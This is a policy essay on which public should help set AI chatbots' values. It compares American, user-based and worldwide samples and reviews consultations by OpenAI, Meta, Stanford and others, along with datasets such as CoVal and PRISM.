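Song gives theoretical reasons for keeping democracy within states. States protect the rights that allow people to participate as equals. Citizens who trust one another are more willing to moderate their claims and accept defeat, because they expect others to do the same next time. Elected representatives also know in advance whom they answer to. Song expects that if every decision had its own voters, people would spend most of their time arguing about who should have a say. An American panel that reported to American agencies would have all these advantages.

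The council of 100 Americans that Frazier proposed in June 2026 would use these institutions, because it would work through federal contracts. Frazier doesn't think Congress should choose the constitutions, because he expects a large share of the public to reject whatever Congress chose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would vet the candidates and test how models trained on each constitution behaved. The center could recall the council to consider amendments if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. After two years, a new council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions. A company could give up federal contracts or offer other models with different rules, but Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business.

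This public makes sense for government use. If a federal agency uses a model to help decide who receives benefits, most of the people subject to its decisions live in the United States, and they can't take their claim to a different agency. However, Frazier describes the council as a body of citizens, and citizenship is not quite the right boundary. Song explains that the all-subjected principle would include foreigners who live under a state's laws and might exclude citizens who have moved abroad.

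A later proposal partly deals with this. In *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, Frazier and Reddie (2026) suggest giving the same hypothetical cases to a panel of the public and to competing models. The government would then favour the models whose conclusions and reasoning most resembled the panel's. Each panel would mirror the population relevant to its subject, which for immigration cases would be the communities that appear before immigration courts. Those communities presumably include many non-citizens. Frazier and Reddie admit that their measure rewards a model for sharing the public's mistakes, and that on abortion or guns there is no single public view for a model to match.

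Also in June, Kris Rose, who has worked on public consultations at Meta, made a broader case in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He argues that Americans distrust both AI and the institutions that would have to govern it. He reports that nearly eight in ten consider it urgent for the government to pursue regulation, but that they disagree about whom to trust with the job. He proposes that the public set values and priorities and that experts put them into practice. He points to local projects such as the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and Utah's Common Ground Panels, and suggests that a council like Frazier's could move the public from giving advice to exercising oversight.

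Rose expects consultation to rebuild trust. His most striking evidence is from Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials introduced digital tools for participation. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid unusually well, so it's hard to know how much the tools contributed. Rose's argument is also about perceived legitimacy, which is not a reason to consult Americans in particular. A company that consults people to reduce their distrust has a reason to ask any public that could cause it trouble, but little reason to ask people too poor or too far away to do so.

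### People with no American vote

Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, warns that a few private firms are writing a new constitution for American life without input from citizens. Those firms' rules also apply to a much larger number of people elsewhere. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports an estimate, based on Sensor Tower data, that almost 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users live outside the United States and Canada. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, reports that most active users on consumer plans now use languages other than English. Americans account for a larger share of Claude's use, 21.6% in figures Anthropic published in September 2025, but the other 78% is still abroad.

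Most of ChatGPT's users must live outside the United States, since even the whole US population would make up less than half of 900 million users, but the exact American share is uncertain. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said India had 100 million weekly users, second only to the United States. If he was ranking countries by users, the United States had more than 100 million, yet the Sensor Tower estimate implies only a little over 90 million for the United States and Canada together. The usage map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) doesn't resolve this, because it ranks countries by messages per person.

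Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, helps explain what is wrong with asking only Americans. He thinks theorists have concentrated too much on the *constituency* (the people who decide) and should also consider the *domain* (where and to whom the decision applies) and the *scope* (the issues it covers). Ideally, a group decides matters that are properly its own, for a place where it alone lives.

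Frazier's council comes close to this as long as its constitutions govern only the US government's models. But Frazier also expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet the same standard, and he counts this as an advantage. The constitutions could then affect people outside the US, although the council would still represent only Americans. For example, if a company found it cheaper to train all its models on one approved constitution, 100 Americans would have chosen the defaults for people in Brazil.

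Song's reasons for tying democracy to the state don't justify that either, because they support Indians deciding for India as much as Americans deciding for the United States.

Someone who favours asking only Americans could reply that foreigners are entitled to fair consideration but not to seats on the panel. Miller points out that job candidates don't sit on the committee that chooses between them, even though they have the most at stake. Employees of a firm bidding for a government contract don't help to award it. An American panel could similarly hear witnesses from abroad and take foreigners' interests into account. This is a good answer for a rule with minor effects abroad. However, candidates are kept off hiring committees because they would favour themselves, and Americans choosing rules for both themselves and Brazilians have the same bias.

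Miller also doubts that including outsiders always helps them, because the existing majority may outvote them or even harden its position. A few foreign seats on an American council might change very little. But most people who live with these rules are outside the United States, so a process that included them in proportion to their numbers would make them the majority.

### The case for asking users

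A company could instead ask its users, wherever they live. Users experience a chatbot's defaults every day and can often describe what is wrong with them. The company can also draw a random sample from its list of accounts, and nobody has such a list for the whole world. Facebook once let all its users vote on some of its policies, but Frazier recounts that the effort failed because of low turnout. A random sample of accounts would not depend on mass turnout.

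The argument for asking users assumes, doubtfully, that using a product gives someone a stronger claim than being affected by it in other ways. A job applicant may never open the chatbot that an employer uses to sort CVs, but is still affected by it. Sampling users is also circular, much like the problem Goodin noticed, because a chatbot's rules influence who uses it. People who stopped using it because it insulted their religion would not be in the sample that could change the rule.

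A user sample also reproduces the company's market. OpenAI leaves countries where it doesn't operate out of its usage map, and they would have no seats in a sample of its users. Rich countries would have too many. Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population:

| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.6 times |
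| Canada | 2.9 times |
| Indonesia | 0.36 times |
| India | 0.27 times |
| Nigeria | 0.2 times |

If seats were allotted in proportion to use, a working-age person in Singapore would be 23 times as likely to get one as a working-age person in Nigeria. The imbalance persists for Claude. Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026) puts India's usage figure at 0.28 in March, 98th of 116 countries. The imbalance may be shrinking for ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that use per person is rising faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere. OpenAI now counts more than a billion users, and a sample that matched them this year could be noticeably unrepresentative next year.

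The company would also have to decide whether to weight users equally, by how many messages they send or by how much money they bring in. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it. The Decoder notes that international users are worth far less to advertisers, and gives the example of Pinterest, which earns $7.64 from an average American user and 21 cents from one elsewhere. A company that depends on advertising therefore has a financial reason to listen to Americans first. If it claims to consult its users, it should commit beforehand to weighting them equally.

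### The case for asking everyone

The case for consulting a worldwide public depends on two premises. The first is that people have an equal claim to be heard wherever they live and whichever products they buy. The second is that a company's rules affect people so widely that any smaller public would leave out many with a stake in them. The second premise is more plausible for the default settings of a chatbot with a billion users than for a tool that one American hospital uses.

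Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Democratising AI* a mini-public drawn from an affected region or from the whole world. They suggest this partly because national institutions can settle only decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies.

Song objects that a worldwide democracy might become a tyranny or impose uniformity on different cultures, that each person would have very little influence, and that people would feel little solidarity with billions of strangers. These are serious objections to a world government, but a sample of 1,000 people advising a company would have no army or police. Its members would need enough goodwill to work with each other, which is much easier to achieve than solidarity among eight billion people. The worry about uniformity still applies, but it also applies to a single set of rules written in California.

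The worldwide sample's weakness is that nobody can enforce its conclusions. If it recommended a rule that Anthropic disliked, no world legislature could compel Anthropic to adopt it. Americans could in principle get Congress to act, although Frazier's low opinion of Congress suggests that this could take a long time. A company could reduce the problem by publicly promising to follow the result, but compliance would still be voluntary.

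A company can recognise that an American sample omits most of its users without solving the boundary problem, the question of who should get to vote on which decisions. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* calls the problem a distraction in thinking about global reform.

### What each rule does to 1,000 seats

The choice of public strongly affects who gets a seat. *125 milyar ziyaretin haritası çıkarıldı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, gives each country's share of visits to AI tools in June 2026. The table divides seats by these shares, as a rough substitute for shares of users, and compares the result with dividing seats by world population or equally among 195 countries.

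| Country | By population | By visits to AI tools | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 214 | 5 |
| India | 178 | 86 | 5 |
| China | 172 | 19 | 5 |
| Indonesia | 35 | 26 | 5 |
| Brazil | 26 | 60 | 5 |
| Bangladesh | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| Germany | 10 | 38 | 5 |
| Canada | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Counting visits gives too much weight to countries where people use AI tools heavily, because someone who visits 100 times counts 100 times. The allocation also varies by product. Americans would have 216 seats if seats followed Claude use, while Americans and Canadians together would have slightly more than 100 if seats followed the Sensor Tower estimate for ChatGPT. Even the lowest of these figures is more than double the US share under population weighting, but all are far below the 1,000 seats Americans had in Anthropic's experiment.

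Weighting by population gives one seat to every 8.2 million people. About a third of countries have fewer than half that many people, so most of them would usually have nobody in the sample. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would get a seat in roughly one sample in 20. India and China would together hold 350 seats. Organisers would have to consider whether participants in China could answer freely.

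Small countries would do little better if seats were allocated by use. The 20 countries on Sözcü's list would take 762 of the 1,000 seats, leaving the other 175 with fewer than 1.4 each on average.

Equal shares guarantee every country a place but give individuals very unequal chances of selection. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have as many seats as India, so each Tuvaluan would be roughly 150,000 times as likely to be chosen as each Indian. Countries that together have less than 5% of the world's population could supply a majority. Five people per country would also be too few to estimate national opinion.

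A compromise would give every country one seat and divide the remaining 805 by population. The United States would then have about 35 and India about 144. Iceland would always have one, though that person would have to speak for the whole country. This design is reasonable for hearing about problems that larger countries would miss, but it is less suitable for measuring world opinion unless the organisers weight the answers to match each country's share of the world's population.

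### Could different places have different rules?

Miller's framework suggests that when a decision affects people who had no part in it, organisers can narrow its domain or scope instead of including those people. For example, a company could set separate defaults for each country and ask each national public about its own. Americans and Indonesians would then each decide how a chatbot talks about alcohol with people in their own country.

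Letting each country's public set its own defaults is attractive for matters of manners and local custom. Seger and colleagues expect discussion among varied groups to show which details people can settle locally. Song's argument also supports this approach best, since each state's public would decide for itself. But the arrangement requires a trustworthy process in every country. Where the government controls public debate, a "national default" on political questions could be the government's choice. A majority could also choose answers that harm a minority, for example by having a chatbot tell gay teenagers that they are ill.

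Personalisation narrows the relevant public further, to one person. If each user could choose how blunt or cautious a chatbot is, nobody would need to poll a nation about it. This works when the user bears the consequences, but not for the rule on describing photographs, where one user's setting could expose a stranger in the picture. Someone also has to decide which settings users may change, and that decision applies to everybody.

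Some rules have to be the same everywhere. If a model helped people make biological weapons in just one country, anyone who wanted help could pretend to be there, and the resulting disease could spread across borders. Few people in any country would vote to allow this, but the choice of public still matters because a strict rule also blocks some legitimate research, including work on vaccines that poorer countries may need most. How much useful science to give up for a given reduction in risk is partly a question of values. A panel of Americans would be answering it for everyone who might catch the disease or need the vaccine.

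## What have samples drawn from many countries looked like?

It is easy to divide 1,000 imaginary seats by population, by AI use or equally among countries, but an organiser can recruit only people it can reach, in languages it can work in. The resulting group may fit none of these formulas. "Global" might then describe the population the organiser claims to represent, recruitment open to people almost anywhere, or only the number of countries participants come from.

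### A thousand people in 19 countries

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company acknowledged that these were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a study of roughly 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and originally came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

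About 333 in every 1,000 participants were American, which is eight times Americans' share of the world's population and about one and a half times their share of visits to AI tools. The other countries averaged about 37 participants each. Even a random sample of 37 people would have a margin of error of about 16 points, and OpenAI's participants opted in, so the sample can't support a precise estimate for any of the 19 countries or for the world.

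The English requirement probably distorted the sample more than the uneven numbers did. OpenAI could correct for having too many Americans by giving their answers less weight, but weighting couldn't recover the opinions of Mexicans who don't read English, because none of them took part. Mexicans who do read English are likely to have had more schooling and more contact with foreigners than most Mexicans, and may agree with Americans more often. If so, the study would make opinion look more uniform across countries than it is.

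OpenAI's ambition here is global, since the company says its systems should reflect the values of all the people it serves. It recruited participants internationally, but left out much of the world.

### Ranking answers instead of rules

OpenAI used artificial prompts, written as if by users, instead of asking participants to read the Model Spec. The prompts covered subjects where the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. One asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. In another, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

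For each prompt, participants saw four possible answers. OpenAI generated three to express different realistic opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its existing models. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and rated statements about what a good answer should do. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts.

This is a sensible way to consult people who would never read a long policy document. It also reveals disagreements that questions about general principles would miss, since two people who both want a chatbot to be "fair" may rank the same four answers differently. But participants could choose only among answers that OpenAI's models had generated, on topics that OpenAI had selected. Someone in Nairobi whose main complaint was that the chatbot misunderstood local ways of speaking might never have seen a prompt that raised the problem.

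OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that 80% of people approve of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the document. The model may have agreed with participants partly because it had already learned what people tend to like. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec, or with another company's rules, and see how far agreement fell.

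An average over a mixed sample can also hide differences between countries. For example, if Americans agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and everyone else 75% of the time, the overall figure would still be 80%.

### What OpenAI changed

Turning thousands of rankings into rules required much interpretation, and OpenAI tried two methods. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker closer to participants' choices. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed.

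OpenAI's staff reviewed the resulting proposals, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the data couldn't show. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and lists this among the study's limitations.

Some proposals clarified existing rules and others changed a principle. The adopted change with the most easily traced wording concerns political content and is mostly a clarification. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI consulting, the old text permitted "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new text permits political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec of 27 October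 contains the new wording. In one of its examples, a user asks for a speech on why a candidate is the best choice in an election, and the model should write it.

OwnYourAI reports that many participants favoured more tailored political content, a more consequential request that OpenAI turned down because it considered the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale too great. Under the October Model Spec, ChatGPT should still refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

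OpenAI points out that participants judged each prompt separately and may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent such messages in bulk. This is a good reason not to adopt the preference immediately, but it is also a weakness of the study's design, because OpenAI could have explained the danger to participants and asked them again.

The other prominent request was for erotica. According to OwnYourAI, a large share of participants supported allowing it for consenting adults, and OpenAI deferred the change until it had better safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman said on 14 October that ChatGPT would eventually allow it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). The Model Spec published two weeks later still barred erotica by default, with exceptions for contexts such as science, history and art.

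The survey may have had little influence on Altman's announcement. He linked the announcement to progress in handling users' mental health problems, and OpenAI says users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024. An English-reading sample, one-third of it American, is also an especially poor guide to world opinion on sexual content.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it was still investing in collective alignment, its name for this kind of consultation.

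### What CoVal adds

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of the reasons. It contains 986 prompts from the original study and about 15,000 criteria for judging answers, such as "Give a factual reply only". Participants rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. Nobody else rated the criteria a participant added, so an unusual idea could not gain wider support.

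The dataset comes in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. For CoVal-core, the researchers used a language model and human review to reduce each prompt's list to about four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. They warn that this version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

This reduction can remove relevant context. In one prompt, a user asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full list includes suggestions to explain the Islamic context, which helps to account for the practice there, and to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The short list drops the suggestion about Islamic context but keeps one to use simple analogies.

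On average, about 17 people dealt with each prompt. If Americans were spread evenly across the prompts, five or six of those people would have lived in the United States, and the other 11 or so would have been too few to represent each of the remaining 18 countries. The group might easily have included nobody who knew Senegal.

Another short list has four criteria for answering a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One is that the answer affirm same-sex relationships as morally and socially equal to heterosexual ones. That criterion probably doesn't reflect what the whole world currently thinks, though many people would defend it as the right rule.

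The cleaning process could also have affected some nationalities more than others. Language models helped remove criteria that seemed unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, and Hitzig and colleagues recognise that these judgements can reflect the models' idiosyncrasies. The process might have kept a vague suggestion in fluent English and removed a useful one in awkward English, although the full dataset retains many entries with spelling and grammatical errors.

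The researchers ran a follow-up with 982 people, including 685 from the original study and 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Participants ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of two answers, they preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for returning participants and newcomers.

This is some evidence that the criteria apply beyond the people who wrote them. But the follow-up averaged fewer than ten newcomers per country, too few to show that the criteria work equally well in each place. The scores matched the group's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs, and predicted individual choices less well. This is to be expected, because combining rankings averages out many of the differences between people, including any between countries.

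Hitzig and colleagues also tested several models in the GPT-5 family and found that the models generally met two of the four core criteria for a prompt. This result is less favorable than 80% agreement, but the measures are not directly comparable, because a participant might agree that one answer is the best of four and still find it inadequate.

### National samples that deliberate

Meta has consulted people in fewer countries at a time but has let them discuss the questions. It runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in *deliberative polls*. In these polls, researchers survey a sample, give its members information and time for discussion, and then survey them again.

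Siu (2025), associate director of the Stanford lab, describes the process in *Let the Public Govern AI*. The organisers recruit representative samples from several countries and give them briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups and question experts and policymakers, neither of which Anthropic's participants did in 2023. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, discuss the forums alongside work that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

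The first forum on generative AI took place in October 2023. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part. They considered how chatbots should interact with people and give advice. The organisers recruited separately in each country, so the forum was effectively four national deliberations on the same questions. Each could provide some evidence about its own country, but the four groups together weren't a sample of any larger public.

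A year later the organisers chose very different countries. *Community Forums*, a list of Meta's events, records 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The subject had changed from chatbots to *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants discussed how agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact.

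In 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring what they called an Industry-Wide Forum, a name that referred to the range of sponsors. The number of countries sampled had fallen to two. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a representative sample of 503 people from the United States and India discussed difficult trade-offs in the design of agents.

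Even with two countries, a combined result depends on how the organisers weight them. Suppose 80% of Indian participants and 40% of American participants wanted an agent to make purchases without asking first. If half the sample came from each country, overall support would be 60%. If the countries were weighted by population, it would be about 72%. The organisers can avoid this choice by reporting each country separately, which is also more useful to a company that could set different defaults in each.

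A forum's "national" result can depend on far fewer people than the organisers first contacted. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 1,068 people answered the initial survey for one of the Indian deliberations. Of these, 570 were in the deliberating group or a control group, and 271 completed the survey after deliberating. A random sample of 271 Indians would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is good enough for many purposes. But nearly half of the original respondents were in neither group, and those who stayed had to be willing to spend much longer on the subject.

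At first, the Indian participants were most excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about using it for social interaction. Siu says that in the forums overall, people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. This sounds like a condition companies should meet, but it leaves them much freedom to decide what counts as informing someone.

Siu says the first two forums had a combined 1,500 people from six countries, but the organisers' own figures add up to about 2,400 people from nine. She also says the Industry-Wide Forum would give companies insight into what "users" want. The forum's target population was broader than users, because a representative sample of Indians would include many people who had never used an AI agent. Including non-users is a strength if the aim is to hear from the public, but it is less useful to a company that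 wants to know why its customers keep switching a feature off.

Meta describes the forums as a source of feedback to complement advice from experts, academics and other stakeholders, and it publishes the findings for other companies, researchers and governments to use. Participants can advise, but the sponsors decide whether to act on their answers.

### Asking the world directly

The Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 experiment, advised the Industry-Wide Forum and linked it to the project's own Global Dialogues series. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* introduces a round on the question "What does the world want from future AI agents?" The round covers how much freedom agents should have when they act for someone, and how to balance values such as convenience, privacy, speed and human oversight.

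The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* says the boundary between an agent acting for a person and acting *as* that person is starting to blur. For example, an agent might negotiate by email in its owner's name. The other party may live in another country and never have agreed to deal with a machine, which is a good reason to ask people beyond the agent's own users.

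Combining the two projects makes sense, because Stanford's forum can show how Americans and Indians respond to arguments, while people in a broader dialogue can raise problems that matter elsewhere. But the question about "the world" is about far more people than any list of countries covers. Before accepting an answer to it as world opinion, a reader would need to know which languages participants could use and how the organisers found them and weighted the results.

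Researchers can also use existing surveys instead of recruiting a new worldwide sample. *PLURAL* (2026) does this because its researchers found it hard to reach a global population through crowdsourcing, meaning paying people online to do small tasks. They use the Integrated Values Survey, which merges the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The samples are nationally representative and typically include at least 1,200 people per country, whereas OpenAI's study averaged a few dozen in each country outside the United States.

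This is a far better basis for describing differences in human values, but a weaker one for deciding how chatbots should behave, because respondents answered general questions about their values and the researchers have to generate artificial training data from those answers. For example, someone who disapproves of divorce may still want a chatbot to explain calmly how to get one.

### Assemblies that public bodies could use

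In a report for Connected by Data, a non-profit, Tim Davies and others complain that few AI principles have emerged from "truly global and inclusive dialogue" (Berkman Klein Center, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). They developed their proposals through interviews and workshops in mid-2024 (Davies, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*). The report sets out five templates for citizens' assemblies on AI (Living Library, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*). In one of them, members of the public would review AI summits and scientific reports.

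The practical advantage of attaching an assembly to a summit is that its recommendations arrive when governments are already discussing the subject, though governments don't have to follow them. The summit's agenda may also not match ordinary people's concerns well, so the assembly would need some freedom to raise other questions.

Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put such ideas into practice. The campaign wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become central to international AI governance. On 31 July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, with practical steps to support a citizens' track there. In September it held workshops, including one online and others in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

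About 30 organisations support the campaign, among them Ugandan Women in AI, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute. Their support shows that stakeholders in many countries want such a process, but not what a cross-section of people in those countries would say about AI.

Community assemblies could reach people whom an English-language online survey misses, because a local host can use the local language and meet in a school hall. But assemblies will tend to appear where an organisation has the money and enthusiasm to hold one, so even 500 excellent local meetings wouldn't be a representative sample of the world unless someone chose the places systematically. They would still be valuable for finding out which problems people notice, which a global assembly could then discuss.

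The European Commission already has a working process for choosing people across borders. The Brussels Times reports that a European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states for three sessions over three months. They discussed AI among many other topics, including social media, media literacy, inequality and crisis preparedness. The panel made 23 recommendations, including proposals for reliable information and safer online spaces.

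The Commission says the proposals will inform its work on democratic resilience and build on the European Democracy Shield, an initiative it presented in November 2025. People without a seat on the panel could contribute through more than 500 local events and an online platform for proposals.

This panel has a more clearly defined population than any of the companies' projects. Its members came from the countries that EU law governs, and the body that convened them can propose that law. Seats can't have been divided exactly by population, however, since Malta would be due only about a fifth of a seat. The panel's remit was also too broad to give much guidance on how a chatbot should answer a particular question.

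### Who is missing

| Process | People | Countries | Recruitment | Task | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 study | About 1,000 | 19 | Volunteers who read English | Rank chatbot answers | Some changes to the Model Spec, others deferred or declined |
| Meta's 2023 forum | Over 1,500 | 4 | Separate national samples | Discuss chatbots | Published as feedback to Meta |
| Meta's 2024 forum | 887 | 5 | National samples | Discuss AI agents | Published as feedback to Meta |
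| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 | 2 | Representative sample | Discuss AI agents | Published as feedback to six companies |
| European Citizens' Panel | About 150 | 27 | Random selection | Make recommendations on democracy, including AI | To inform Commission policy |
| Surveys used by *PLURAL* | 156,658 | 92, including territories | National samples | Answer questions about values | Artificial training data |

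The number of countries a process includes is a poor measure of how much of the world's population it covers. The United States and India together have about 22% of that population, while the EU's 27 countries have between 5% and 6%.

Language excludes people in less obvious ways than geography. An organiser can translate a questionnaire, but a live discussion requires interpreters or separate groups for each language. Separate groups are cheaper and let people speak naturally, but an argument that persuades the Portuguese speakers may never reach the Hindi speakers. Translation also has to preserve the point of a question. A chatbot answer that seems friendly in English can seem disrespectful in a language with formal and informal words for "you", so participants may judge the translation instead of the rule.

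People without reliable internet access can't join an online survey or a long video discussion. Someone who shares a phone with relatives might manage a short survey but not a weekend of discussion, so online deliberation can exclude more people than a poll. Organisers could lend devices and pay for data, or hold meetings in person, as the European panel did when it finished its work in Brussels. But in-person meetings are difficult for people who can't travel or leave their jobs and children.

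Political freedom affects what people are willing to say once they have joined. A Saudi participant in Meta's 2024 forum could probably say frankly whether an AI agent should book a restaurant without asking, but would take a much greater risk by saying that a chatbot should criticise the royal family, particularly in a group discussion with strangers. A private survey is safer, but only if participants believe the organiser's promise to keep their answers confidential. OpenAI's study found some of its largest disagreements over political content, the subject that people under repressive governments have the most reason to keep quiet about.

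## Do different samples give different answers?

The choice of sample matters more if it changes the rules a chatbot follows. If every public wanted the same things, asking only Americans might be unfair to everyone else, but the chatbot would turn out the same. Comparing existing consultations can't show whether different samples choose different rules. Anthropic asked Americans to vote on principles and OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank answers, so their results could differ because of the participants, the task or the way staff combined the responses. Studies that change only the participants provide better evidence.

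### How far a new sample can move a result

Suppose a group's share of a sample changes, while opinions inside and outside the group stay the same. Then

change in overall support = change in the group's share × gap in support between the group and everyone else

If graduates make up 60% of a survey panel but only 40% of the population, and support for a rule is 10 percentage points higher among graduates than among other people, correcting the imbalance would lower measured support by 2 points (0.2 × 10). That would change the outcome of only a very close vote. Replacing an all-American sample with a worldwide one cuts Americans' share from 100% to about 4%, so a 10-point gap between Americans and everyone else would move the result by almost 10 points. Choosing a different target population will usually change the result more than balancing a sample within it, unless the gaps between graduates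 and non-graduates are much larger than those between countries.

### Who chooses the model, and who likes it

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how the choice of sample affects which chatbot ranks highest. In late 2023, the researchers paid 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. The participants included US and UK samples matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, but the full group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

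Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

The ranking of the models varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation could be chance, because random samples of 100 participants also disagreed considerably about which of the top ten models was best.

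Some of the difference could also come from what people talked about. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did, and topics affected the rankings. The model Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those with no set theme, while Claude 2 did the opposite. However, people disagreed about the replies even when they had asked almost the same question. In one cluster of conversations, seven religious and seven non-religious people all asked whether God exists.

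Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the representative US sample, and other groups of 100 that included only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers repeated the draws many times and checked how well the chosen models suited the whole sample and the people the restricted groups left out.

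Larger random groups made better choices than smaller ones. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people of both sexes. The researchers compared the groups using *first-order stochastic dominance*. One way of choosing a group dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of satisfaction and more likely to reach some. This shows which method is better but not by how much.

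More troubling, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose at least as well for the US population as representative groups did, judged by average rating, but non-white people were worse off. Suppose 70% of a population is white, and white people rate model A at 80 and model B at 70, while everyone else rates A at 50 and B at 70. Model A has the higher average, 71 to 70, even though the minority rates it 20 points lower than B. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that an all-white group had chosen well by picking A.

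The choice of sample affects which people get a model they like, but any single model will disappoint many of them. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a US participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others picked at random. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model.

### Training on a balanced panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained new models on PRISM's ratings to test whether a model would better reflect the American public's values if its training data came from people who matched that public demographically.

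Their pool contained 1,394 PRISM participants, whose ratings yielded 57,750 comparisons between a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They then used LEXIMIN, a selection algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues designed for citizens' assemblies, to draw a panel of 145, the largest that could come within 10% of every quota.

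They used the lottery in two ways. One model learned only from the 145 people on the panel. Another learned from the whole pool, but each person's comparisons had a weight equal to that person's chance of selection. If πᵢ is person *i*'s chance of selection and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that person's comparisons, the training program tries to minimise

weighted error = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + π₁₃₉₄L₁₃₉₄) / 145

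This equals the average error over all the panels the lottery might have drawn. The weighted version therefore keeps everyone's data and, on average, estimates the same quantity as the panel.

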